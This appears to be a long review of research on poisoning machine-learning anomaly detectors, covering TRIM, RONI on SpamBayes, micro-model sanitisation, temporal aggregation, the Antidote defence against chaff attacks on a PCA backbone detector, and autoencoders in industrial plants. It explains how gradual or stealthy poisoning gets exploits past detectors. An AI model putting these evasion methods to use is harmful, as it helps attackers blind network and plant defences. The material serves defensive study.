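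A filter can do more harm than just missing the poison. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) studies models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. The attacker in this study balances causing large prediction errors against keeping the poison close to the honest data, and knows the training data and the model but not which filter the operator uses.

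In tests of several published defences on four real data sets, most led to larger errors than using no defence when the attacker gave most weight to staying hidden. However, without a defence, these attacks caused less damage than more conspicuous ones.

The TRIM defence can miss poisoned points that are each only slightly wrong. It fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, fits the model again to those, and repeats. This works if the poisoned points have the largest errors. But enough poisoned points close to the clean data pull the model towards them, until some clean points have larger errors than the poisoned ones. TRIM then removes those clean points, and the next model is even closer to what the attacker wants. In one artificial example, TRIM removed several clean points and none of the poisoned ones.

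A continually retrained detector could have the same problem, because each honest point the filter removes raises the attacker's share of the remaining points.

Operators also have to tell many filters how much poison to remove, but they can't know the amount in advance. Even when Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact amount, it began to fail in another artificial example once poison made up about 24% of the data.

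A proposed replacement, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and removes examples that fall outside the resulting band. Poison that disagrees with the honest data makes the model less certain and widens the band, so the filter is less likely to remove honest examples. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when poison made up more than about 20 to 30% of the data. DUTI, which relies on a small set of trusted examples, also did well on three of the four data sets.

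BayesClean needs no trusted data, but it computes its band from the poisoned data, and a wider band lets an attacker's points be further off and still pass. The attacks in these tests were not designed to exploit that. The experiments deliberately excluded drift by dividing the data at random, so they don't show how often BayesClean would wrongly treat a real change as poison.

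## Do comparisons with earlier data and earlier models help?

An operator can also compare new data with something saved earlier, such as a set of trusted examples, a series of old models or a backup of the detector. An attacker who can only send new data cannot alter anything saved before the attack began, but may still do harm with data that passes the comparison.

### Measuring what each point does to the model

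Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures how a point affects accuracy, regardless of how unusual the point looks. The operator trains one model on trusted data and a second on the same data plus the candidate point. Both models then classify a quiz set of trusted examples with known labels. If the second model makes clearly more mistakes, the operator discards the candidate.

Nelson tested RONI on SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then labels each message as legitimate, spam or unsure. Nelson set aside 50 of about 1,000 trusted messages for calibration and drew three pairs of training and quiz sets from the rest, with 100 messages in each set. Nelson used the calibration messages to measure how much accuracy normally varies when one message is added to the training set. RONI rejected a candidate message if adding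 it reduced accuracy, on either spam or legitimate mail, to more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

The main attacks in these tests tried to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. Getting an exploit accepted is the opposite goal, but both can be done by poisoning the training data. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. Once the recipient marks them as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the most damaging version of the attack left SpamBayes recognising only 4.6% of legitimate messages. RONI caught every dictionary message, which brought the figure back to 95%.

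A focused attack aims at one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain and sends spam that includes them. RONI removed only 7% of these attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Most of the attacks still worked:

| Target's words guessed | Target recognised as legitimate, without RONI | With RONI |
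|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Nelson's explanation is that a dictionary attack disrupts the classification of all kinds of mail, including the mail in the quiz sets, while the message a focused attack targets may not resemble any mail in those sets.

Gradual poisoning of an anomaly detector resembles the focused attack, but its small steps make RONI's task even harder. In a centroid detector trained on 100 points, one more point moves the centre by at most a hundredth of the radius. The detector's verdict on a quiz point changes only if that point lies in the narrow region the boundary crosses. Usually no quiz point does, so RONI accepts one candidate after another. It tests each point separately and doesn't measure their combined effect.

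Testing a whole day's data as one batch would fix that, but even a whole batch from a well-aimed attack can add very few false alarms. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the detector's false-alarm rate stayed at or below about 0.5% while its centre moved far enough to admit an exploit. In a quiz set of 100 normal requests, a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% adds less than half a false alarm on average.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed an attack called StingRay that chooses poisoned points closely resembling existing training data and limits the damage to everything except the target. It worked against four applications using three kinds of learning algorithm. It also got past three defences, including a version of RONI they had extended to check whether a candidate point causes errors on the target itself. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data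 Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this check requires the defender to know the attacker's target. An operator who already had the exploit could block it directly, without needing the check.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. It proposes that defenders use a clean model to identify the examples that are easiest to poison, and give those extra protection. An operator of an anomaly detector could do something similar by keeping a collection of known exploits and recording how far each lies outside the detector's boundary. A steady fall in one of those distances would show up long before the detector accepted the exploit. This would probably help only against exploits similar to those in the collection.

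RONI also needs a lot of computation because, with three pairs of sets, it must train three new models for every candidate. The research institute whose traffic Kloft and Laskov recorded would have to train about 43,500 models a day, which is easy with a centroid detector but infeasible with a large neural network.

### Small models from different times

Operators often have no trusted examples, only a long recording of traffic that may already contain attacks. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) assume that any particular attack appears in only a few short periods of such a recording. They cut the recording into slices and train a separate detector, called a micro-model, on each. Every micro-model then labels each packet as normal or abnormal. If the fraction that label a packet abnormal exceeds a voting threshold *V*, they remove the packet. They train the final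 detector on the remaining packets.

An attack survives this if enough micro-models have learned it as normal. When a fraction *p* of the micro-models have done so and the rest flag it, the filter removes the attack only if

1 − *p* > *V*

With *V* = 0.45, the filter can tolerate an attack that has poisoned up to 55% of the slices. Lowering *V* raises this limit, but the filter then also removes legitimate packets just because they are rare.

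Cretu and colleagues tried this on 500 hours of traffic from each of three university servers. They used the first 300 hours to build the micro-models, the next 100 to train the final detector, and the last 100 for testing. Three-hour slices, which gave 100 micro-models, and voting thresholds between 0.15 and 0.45 worked best. Giving more weight in the vote to micro-models trained on more packets helped slightly. The detectors were PAYL and Anagram, which checks packets for short byte sequences absent from its training data.

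| Detector | Server | Attacks detected, before and after filtering | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | first web server | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram | second web server | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram | mailing lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| PAYL | first web server | 0% → 77% | 0.8% → 6.6% |
| PAYL | second web server | 40% → 61% | 6.0% → 10.4% |
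| PAYL | mailing lists | 64% → 87% | 64.1% → 2.4% |

Anagram detected nothing at first because its training data contained the same attacks as the test data. The improvements are large, but they were measured on only 70 to 99 attack packets per server, all from four attacks on the same forum software.

The assumption about short periods is essential. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final detector, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29 and 38%. Varying the attack was less effective. When every slice contained 20 samples of attack code that a program had rewritten to look different each time, the micro-models still flagged all 100 attack samples in the data for the final detector.

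When an attack is present in every slice of the training data, Cretu and colleagues suggest comparing models across sites instead of across time periods. Each site builds a model of the traffic it has rejected and sends it to the others, which remove matching packets from their own training data. In their tests, one server had learned an attack as normal while the other two had caught it. The exchange raised the poisoned server's detection rate from about 50% to 100%. A quick way of comparing the models raised false alarms to roughly double or more, while a slower one, which re-examined the training packets and took 11 to 33 minutes, did not increase them. The exchange only works if some sites have escaped the attack.

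### Replacing the oldest micro-model

The system in *Casting out Demons* cleans a recording once. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, 2009) extends it to update continually. The extended system keeps 25 micro-models, covering about 75 hours of traffic. Each new micro-model replaces the oldest, and the micro-models then vote on the traffic from their own slices to produce the training data for a new detector.

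The system also chooses its own settings. It ends a slice once few new byte sequences are appearing, on average after about two hours and 20 minutes. It sets the threshold to the smallest value that keeps most of the packets on which the micro-models disagree. This gave 0.35 for one web server and 0.02 for the mailing lists. In a single cleaning of the recorded traffic, automatic settings reduced Anagram's detection rate on the web server from 100% to 93% and made no difference on the mailing lists.

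Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the micro-models can construct points that all of them accept, and use those points to poison the next micro-model. How effective this is depends on whether any of the micro-models were trained before the attack began.

The effect can be calculated for centroid detectors. Assume that a point has to pass every existing micro-model before a new one trains on it, and that all the micro-models from before the attack have the same centre. An attack point can then lie at most one radius from that centre, however many points the attacker sends. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of each slice, the new micro-model's centre moves by at most ν radii. Kloft and Laskov are right that the new micro-model is poisoned, but later ones can't move any further as long as new points must still pass one clean micro-model. Like any other clean reference, old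 micro-models therefore stop an attacker from reaching distant targets but make little difference to near ones.

In the updating system, the last clean micro-model expires after 25 slices. The remaining micro-models are then all centred at ν, so attack points can lie at 1 + ν and the next centre moves to ν + ν². As with a daily cache, the centre eventually approaches the usual ceiling of ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 16% of the traffic gets the farthest of Kloft and Laskov's 20 web exploits accepted soon after the first 75 hours. Against exponential forgetting with *n* = 1,000 at ten requests a minute, this takes about five and a half hours, so the micro-models delay the attack by about three days.

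This calculation overstates the protection. In Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues' system, each new micro-model learns from the unfiltered traffic of its own slice before the vote, so the attacker can skip the small steps and put the exploit itself into every slice. With a threshold of 0.35 and equal weights, the filter keeps the exploit once 17 of the 25 micro-models have learned it as normal, which takes 51 hours at three hours per slice. With a threshold of 0.02, all 25 must have learned it, which takes 75 hours. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models, but add that the attacker would have to know or guess how quickly the system adapts.

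### A guarantee that depends on time

In both calculations, the attacker has to wait for clean models to expire, and sending more data doesn't shorten the wait. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, built a formal guarantee on this idea. They describe an attack by its earliness (how long ago it began) and its duration (the time between its first and last poisoned points), and they put no limit on the number of poisoned points. The attacker may choose when to send data but cannot forge its arrival date.

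Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each period on data from the last few periods. The most recent *k* models then classify each input by majority vote. Cretu and colleagues' system instead uses voting to choose which data to keep, and a single model detects anomalies.

Take an operator who trains a model each month on that month's data and lets the latest 11 vote. An exploit arrives, and nine models label it abnormal. The two oldest label it normal. If an attack began three months ago, it can have influenced only the three newest models. In the worst case it turns all three:

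| Attack began | Abnormal votes it cannot change | Most votes for "normal" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 9 | 2 | flagged |
| 3 months ago | 6 | 5 | flagged |
| 4 months ago | 5 | 6 | possibly accepted |

No attack that began within the last three months could get this exploit accepted, even if the attacker supplied every training point in that time. One that began four months ago might succeed. The guarantee varies by input because it depends on how clearly the models agree, and the operator can calculate it from the votes alone.

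The calculation for duration is similar, except that the attack may have happened at any time. If each model trains on *b* months of data, poison sent over τ months can get into τ + *b* − 1 models. With *b* = 1, the result for the exploit in the example is safe from attacks lasting up to three months. With *b* = 3, a two-month attack can influence four models, which is enough to change the result, so the guarantee covers only one-month attacks.

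Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017. The models assigned each headline to one of 41 categories and were tested on each month's headlines after training on earlier months. With 24 voting models, each trained on one month, a sizeable share of the classifications were provably safe from attacks that had begun at most 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted at most 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54% of a single model trained on the latest month. Wang and Feizi calculated these figures from the votes and did not carry out any attacks.

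The proof doesn't depend on the kind of model, so it should also cover anomaly detectors that output "normal" or "abnormal". But the guarantee for duration requires each model to learn only from its own periods. Under the self-admission rule, an earlier model's output determines what a later one may learn, so the effects of poison can outlast the attack. Without the rule, an attacker can poison a month's model with copies of the exploit instead of working in small steps. The guarantee for earliness holds either way, because an attack can't alter a model that was finished before it began.

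Temporal aggregation therefore defends well against a large amount of poison added over a short time, but poorly against an attacker who persists. It offers no guarantee once the attacker has kept going for more than half the period that the voting models cover, which is about a year with 24 monthly models.

Splitting the data by something other than time does not give the same protection. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) poisoned malware detectors with working Windows programs that looked much like normal training samples. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 92% of its targets on average. One defence divided the training data into five parts and had five models vote. Others removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. For most combinations of detector and defence, the attack's success rate stayed close to the undefended rate.

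### Going back to an earlier model

An operator who discovers an attack can restore a model saved before the attack began. The operator doesn't have to judge individual points, and restoring the model removes all the poison at once, provided that the saved model is clean and the operator doesn't retrain it on the poisoned data.

Gradual poisoning makes it hard to know how far back an operator must go to find a clean model. Suppose an attacker with 16% of the traffic is working towards the farthest exploit against exponential forgetting with *n* = 1,000. At ten requests a minute, a model saved an hour before the detector accepts the exploit has already moved 0.171 of the 0.179 radii needed. If the operator restores that model and the attack continues, the detector accepts the exploit again an hour later. A model saved the previous night would be clean, but an attacker who took several weeks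 would have poisoned that one too.

Old models could help to date the attack, but only once someone has found an exploit that the current detector accepts. The operator can then run the exploit through each saved model. If the models up to June flag it and those from July onwards accept it, the attack was probably under way by June, so the operator should restore a model from some time before then.

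Few studies seem to examine rollback on its own. Wang and Feizi suggest combining their approach with methods that trace poisoned data after an attack has succeeded. If every attack took months and operators could reverse it soon after it worked, attackers would gain little for their effort. But *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which concerns models that predict how an environment will respond to a system's actions, notes that harm may occur before monitoring reveals that the model is faulty. One defence it examines screens data before training, flagging any new observation that differs too much from a reference model's prediction. An attacker can evade this test by keeping each difference small.

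### Old references reject real change

Each of these defences treats a departure from earlier data or models as a sign of poisoning, but legitimate data also change over time. Nelson warns that RONI may reject a new type of spam that the user has labelled correctly, because it is unlike earlier spam and may share words with legitimate mail. The filter would then learn about the new spam more slowly. Even without an attack, RONI removed about 3% of ordinary messages. SpamBayes's accuracy fell from 98% to 95% on legitimate mail but rose from 80% to 87% on spam.

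In Wang and Feizi's tests on headlines, adding older training data lowered accuracy for some topics and raised it for others. A model trained on the latest month classified 59% of world-news headlines correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52% to 62%, presumably because travel writing changes less and the extra examples helped.

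Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues compared a detector with a fixed reference to one that kept replacing its micro-models, using traffic from the same web server recorded months apart. Both raised more alerts when the newer traffic began. The updating detector's alert rate soon fell back below 1%, while the fixed detector's stayed at about 7%. On a server with 14,500 requests a day, those rates mean fewer than 145 daily alerts for the updating detector and about 1,000 for the fixed one.

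Replacing old micro-models solves this problem by giving up the clean reference. If a point must pass all 25 centroid micro-models, normal data can drift by at most one radius in 75 hours before the oldest micro-model starts rejecting it. An attacker who supplies all the data can move the centre just as fast, as with a sliding window.

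## What happened when a network-traffic detector was retrained every week under attack?

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that was retrained each week on only the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. They poisoned it gradually over many weeks, then tried a different way of estimating what normal traffic looks like. Nelson's dissertation gives the details.

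### A detector for a whole network

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector in 2004. It monitors a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between cities, for sudden surges such as a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic. The tests used data from Abilene, the backbone of the US research network Internet2. Abilene had 12 nodes, which gives 144 possible pairs of entry and exit nodes. The traffic between each pair is called a flow.

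An operator inside the backbone can directly observe only the total traffic on each link, not the individual flows. Abilene had 54 links, with two for each of the 15 connections between nodes (one per direction) and two for each node (one into the network and one out). Measuring all of them in a five-minute interval gives one point in 54 dimensions, and a week gives 2,016 points. A surge in one flow adds the same amount to every link on its route, so each flow corresponds to a fixed direction in this space.

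The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean from a set of points, finds the direction along which they vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector splits each new point into the part that lies along these four directions and a remainder, called the residual. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold calculated from the training data.

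The accepted region therefore stretches without limit along the four learned directions and is narrow in all the others, rather than being a ball around the mean. Even a huge surge in traffic can pass without an alarm if it follows a learned direction, so an attacker gains more by rotating one of those directions than by moving the centre.

Without poisoning, few flows would have let an attack go unnoticed. Nelson measured how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added to a flow, and for 99% of flows it typically grew by at least one unit. The exceptions were the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay so close to the learned directions that an attack along them could go unnoticed.

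### How added traffic turns a learned direction

The attacker in this study plans to flood a victim through the backbone and controls either a router or enough computers at one entry node. Before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow. The attacker cannot delay or delete other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose there are only two links and the detector keeps one direction. Traffic on link A swings widely, while traffic on link B, which carries the attacker's flow, hardly varies. PCA learns a direction along A, so a surge of *s* units on B is all residual. Now the attacker adds chaff to B that rises by *k* units whenever traffic on A rises by one. The points then lie close to a line with slope *k*, and PCA learns that line instead. A later surge of *s* units on B alone leaves a residual of only

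*s*/√(1 + *k*²)

With *k* = 2, the squared residual, which the detector compares with its threshold, falls to a fifth of its earlier value.

A constant stream of chaff would achieve nothing here, because it raises the mean without adding variation. Bursts work much better because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. One burst of 10 units adds roughly as much variance as 100 bursts of one unit, using a tenth of the traffic.

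The study compared attackers with different amounts of information. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the traffic *x* on one entry link and adds

(*x* − α)^θ

whenever *x* exceeds α, usually the link's average, and nothing otherwise. The exponent θ sets the strength of the attack. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but Nelson used the case to explore the limits of the method. Even this attacker does best, in an approximate analysis, by putting all the chaff on the target flow's own links.

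The attacker's share of the data means something different here than for a centroid detector, where the attacker submits separate points. Here each point records honest traffic from the whole network, and the attacker can alter as many of the week's 2,016 points as they like by adding a little traffic to each.

### Poisoning a single week

In the single-week experiment, Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of real traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They chose these weeks because the unpoisoned detector did best on them. They poisoned each of the 144 flows in a separate trial. In each trial, they simulated a flood along the poisoned flow in every five-minute interval of the test week, for a total of about 290,000 floods at each level of poisoning.

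Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the attacked links by 10%, the detector missed 28% with the locally informed attacker and 38% with the globally informed one. With 30% extra traffic, the globally informed attacker got about 90% of floods through, though Nelson notes that so much chaff would probably attract attention. The uninformed attacker got the fewest floods through.

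Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed the detector. Nelson also compared missed floods with false alarms at every possible threshold, and when the locally informed attacker added 20% extra traffic, the detector did little better than guessing. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier report on the same work, says that keeping more than four directions did not help either, probably because the chaff can capture each extra direction too.

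The false-alarm figures are less certain than those for missed floods, because nobody knew which intervals of the real recording contained anomalies. The study treated traffic as normal if it was close to a smoothed version of the flow's own history.

### Poisoning that grows every week

The multi-week experiment used simulated traffic because real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector often did badly from one week to the next even without an attack. The simulated weeks Nelson describes all follow the same pattern, with cycles fitted to the real flows, random noise and occasional harmless surges. These conditions are ideal for PCA, so the detector probably did better than it would have on real traffic.

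The detector for week *m* was trained only on traffic from week *m* − 1, excluding every five-minute interval that the previous detector had flagged. The first detector was trained on clean traffic.

The locally informed attacker then added more chaff every week, so that average traffic on the attacked links grew by a constant factor each week. In the final week the attacker stopped sending chaff and launched the flood. The table gives the results for ordinary PCA and the total increase in traffic by then, compounded from the weekly growth.

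| Weekly growth factor | Floods missed | Total increase in traffic by then | Chaff rejected each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | rose slowly over many weeks | 10% after 10 weeks | about 5% |
| 1.02 | over 50% after 10 weeks | 22% | about 5% |
| 1.05 | 50% after 3 weeks | 16% | about 5% |
| 1.15 | over 70% after 3 weeks | 52% | more at first, about 5% after a month |

About 95% of the chaff in the three slower attacks therefore entered the next training set. The detector rejected more of the fastest attack's chaff in the early weeks, but enough got through to rotate the directions the detector had learned, and it then stopped detecting the rest.

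*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a shorter report on the study, concludes that gradual attacks need significantly less chaff and only moderately more time. The reduction in chaff looks smaller once the weekly growth is compounded. A locally informed attacker who poisoned a single week needed about 18% extra traffic to get half the floods through. At 5% growth a week, the gradual attacker reached the same success rate with about 16% extra in the last week, on top of the chaff added in earlier weeks. One figure also comes from real traffic and the other from simulated traffic. The gradual attacker's clear advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before.

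Discarding old data did not protect the detector because, like a sliding window, it removed the clean weeks that would have diluted the poison. Suppose the detector had instead pooled the last ten weeks, with only the latest three poisoned at 5% growth. If the spread of the chaff is proportional to its volume, the chaff would have added only about 15% as much variance as it did in the last week alone. That would have made the attack much slower, but ten weeks of real Abilene traffic might have matched the following week even less closely than one week did.

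The short memory speeds up recovery. Once the chaff stops, the attacker has at most a week to launch the flood, if the detector still accepts enough normal traffic to retrain on.

The self-admission rule failed because the filter had also been trained on poisoned data, as happens in a centroid detector. The experiment doesn't show how much each policy contributed to the failure, since Nelson reports no run with a longer window or without removing flagged intervals.

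### Limiting the influence of extreme points

The proposed defence, also called Antidote, changes how the detector estimates the main directions. A robust estimator can keep every point and still limit how much extreme points affect the result, whereas a filter must either keep or discard each point.

Ordinary PCA looks for directions of high variance, and variance is very sensitive to extreme values. Antidote replaces it with the median absolute deviation (MAD). For a list of numbers *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, this is

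MAD = median of |*rᵢ* − median(*r*)|

The readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a MAD of 1. If the last reading becomes 100, the standard deviation jumps to about 44, while the MAD is still 1. An attacker has to control half the readings to make the MAD arbitrarily large, and no measure of spread can do better.

Antidote also replaces the mean with the spatial median, the position with the smallest total distance to all the points. It then looks for the direction along which the points have the largest MAD. No formula gives this direction, so Antidote uses PCA-Grid, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-Grid takes its best direction so far, *w*, and one of the coordinate axes, *e*, and tests a range of combinations

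cos(φ)*w* + sin(φ)*e*

for evenly spaced angles φ. It keeps the best one, moves on to the next axis, and repeats the whole process with a narrower range of angles. Once it has settled on a direction, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next.

The threshold had to change as well. PCA-Grid doesn't bend its directions to fit extreme points, so some points have very large residuals. The usual threshold assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, in which such values hardly ever occur. Applied to PCA-Grid, it came out far too low and would have flagged a lot of normal traffic. Antidote instead assumes a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails. To flag a fraction β of normal traffic, it sets the threshold for the squared residual at

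*c* + *b* ln(1/(2β))

where *c* is the median of the squared residuals in the training data and *b* is proportional to their MAD. A few huge residuals barely change either number, so an attacker cannot easily raise the threshold with a few large bursts.

### How much Antidote helped

On clean traffic, Antidote was almost as accurate as ordinary PCA. In the single-week experiment, it missed about half as many floods as PCA at any level of chaff. With 5% extra traffic it was more accurate overall, and the gap widened as more was added. With 10% extra, it did better on most of the 144 flows, and both detectors were nearly perfect on the flows where PCA did better.

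The globally informed attack, the most damaging against PCA, was the least damaging against Antidote. This is weaker evidence of Antidote's robustness than it seems, because the attacker had optimised the chaff against PCA. Crude random chaff worked about as well against Antidote as it had against PCA. Nelson explains that it shifts roughly half the week's intervals by the same amount, which leaves two clusters and no clear way to tell which is normal. The MAD can also resist contamination only up to half the data. An attacker who can add a little traffic to any interval can contaminate half the intervals without controlling half the network's traffic.

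Over many weeks, the difference between the detectors was larger:

| Weekly growth factor | Floods missed by Antidote | Chaff rejected by Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 and 1.02 | rose slowly, below 20% after 10 weeks | about 9% each week |
| 1.05 and 1.15 | peaked within a few weeks, then fell | about 10% at first, most of it within a few weeks |

The faster attacks failed against Antidote because large amounts of chaff turned its directions only slightly. The chaff still had large residuals, so the detector flagged it, and removing the flagged data left the next training set cleaner. The same removal rule had failed with PCA, so letting a detector filter its own training data can work if the poison that gets past it has little effect on the next detector.

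Antidote reduced the effect of the slow attacks less. It missed more floods as the weeks went on, although the increase seemed to level off eventually. Antidote therefore slows a gradual attacker but still allows some progress.

Besides losing a little accuracy on clean data, the defence uses a search that takes more computation than ordinary PCA and finds only approximately the best directions. When the system removes a flagged interval, it also discards the honest traffic from all 144 flows in that interval, and robust estimation does not recover it.

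Antidote also doesn't solve the underlying detector's other problems. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that PCA was hard to tune on Abilene and on the European backbone Geant, even without an attacker. Its results depended heavily on how many directions the operator kept, and a routing failure could distort the learned directions much as chaff does.

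### Attacks aimed at robust estimators

Nelson did not determine what the worst attack on Antidote would be, but thought that no attack was likely to disable it completely. Later work on other robust methods gives some idea of how an attacker might proceed.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which introduced the TRIM defence, points out that an attacker on robust regression can avoid using extreme points. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) applies the same idea to systems that average contributions from many computers, some of them malicious. The robust rules it attacks start filtering only when the contributions vary too much in some direction, and the limit has to be higher than the variation among honest contributions. The attacker chooses the malicious contributions so that the variation stays just below this limit, and the rule removes none of them.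 The average then moves as far as the theory allows, by an amount that grows with the square root of the attacker's share of the contributions.

Small shifts of this kind can add up. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that, when many computers train a model together, any rule that ignores past rounds can be left with a permanent error. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) keeps a history of each participant's contributions, which works only if attackers cannot change identity between rounds. Antidote keeps no such history, apart from what last week's detector passes on through its filter. A backbone operator could record traffic growth on each link, since links don't change identity, but the record would also include legitimate growth.

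The number of dimensions is another difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the median and the MAD are robust for a single list of numbers, but that with many dimensions an attacker can hide poison in a slanting direction that looks harmless on every axis. PCA-Grid examines slanting directions, but only those its search reaches. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), researchers have since found efficient estimators whose error depends on the share of corrupted points and not on the number of dimensions.

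Those guarantees still assume that most points are untouched. *On the adversarial robustness of robust estimators* (2018) drops that assumption and lets the attacker alter every point, which is closer to what chaff can do. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, do the same for ordinary PCA, and limit only the total size η of the changes. In the simplest case, where the detector keeps every direction present in the data and no training point is a combination of the others, the best attack that changes the data along a single pattern turns the learned subspace by an angle of

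arcsin(η/σ)

where σ measures how far the data spread in their weakest direction. Once η exceeds σ, the attacker can turn the subspace by a full 90 degrees. If the detector keeps only the *k* strongest directions, the result depends on η and on the spread in the *k*-th direction and the one after it. For the Abilene detector, these are the fourth and fifth. If they are nearly equal, a small change is enough to swap them.

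### Can newer methods recover the true directions?

Researchers are still working on how to find the directions that honest data follow when many other points are corrupt. An older proposal, *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016), first recovers those directions and then uses them to remove malicious examples. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) notes that efficient methods with a guarantee are known only under extra assumptions about the honest or the corrupt points. One well-known method by Hardt and Moitra works as long as the corrupt fraction is below

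1 − *k*/*d*

where *k* is the number of directions to recover and *d* the number of dimensions. With Abilene's 4 directions and 54 links, this would be 93%, far more than the MAD can tolerate.

But the guarantee requires the corrupt points to be scattered with no pattern of their own, and chaff has a strong pattern. Every poisoned point is an honest point plus some amount of traffic in one fixed direction, the route of the target flow. If honest traffic lay exactly in a four-dimensional subspace, all the poisoned points would lie in a five-dimensional one, and the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also assumes that honest points lie exactly in such a subspace, which honest traffic doesn't. *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026), which analyses another robust method, also assumes honest points without noise.

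*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) comes closer to the backbone attack because it lets an adversary move every point by a limited amount. Its algorithm tests whether a sizeable share of the points lies near some low-dimensional subspace. But an operator facing chaff already knows that such a subspace exists and needs to know whether the detector has learned the right one.

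Work on the Internet2 network has moved towards other detectors. *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026) builds two of them into a traffic-forecasting system. Isolation Forest flags points that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest, and Local Outlier Factor flags points in unusually sparse regions. Neither depends on a few learned directions, so the attack on PCA would not work on them unchanged, but both still learn from traffic that an attacker can add to.

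## Do the results hold for neural detectors in industrial plants?

The centroid detector and PCA are simple enough for researchers to calculate how poison affects them. Many detectors proposed for industrial plants are neural networks, and the evidence about those comes mostly from experiments. Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai concluded in 2020 that such detectors were hard to poison. By 2022, they and their colleagues had poisoned these detectors on every data set they tried.

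### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. In a plant, the input is a short sequence of sensor readings and the states of pumps and valves. In one version that Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues tested in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), 20 time steps of four signals gave 80 numbers, which the network compressed to 53 before rebuilding all 80. Because it can't simply copy its input, the network has to learn regularities, such as a tank filling while its inlet valve is open. The operator trains it only on data from normal operation, so it reproduces normal readings closely and makes larger errors on readings that break those regularities.

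At each time step *t*, the detector takes the largest error on any signal *j*:

*eₜ* = max |*x̂ₜⱼ* − *xₜⱼ*|

where *x* is the reading and *x̂* is the network's reconstruction of it. It raises an alarm only if this reconstruction error stays above a threshold for a whole run of steps, such as the last ten, so that a brief spike doesn't cause a false alarm.

Kravchik and colleagues scaled each signal so that its normal range ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and usually set the threshold at 0.2. Suppose the network's reconstruction of a tank level differs from the reported level by 0.3, and its errors on the other signals are below 0.1. The reconstruction error is then 0.3, and ten such steps in a row raise an alarm. If poisoning trains the network to reproduce the false level more closely, so that the error falls to 0.19, the same reading no longer raises an alarm.

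### A sensor that lies

The attacker in these studies has taken over a sensor and sends false readings to both the plant's controller and the detector. The attacker can report a low level in a full tank, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The attacker also knows the detector's neural network and when it retrains.

On a website, honest requests keep arriving whatever the attacker does. In a plant, an attacker who compromises a sensor replaces its true readings and can supply all of that sensor's data for as long as they like. The only honest data left come from the other sensors, and the false readings have to be consistent with them.

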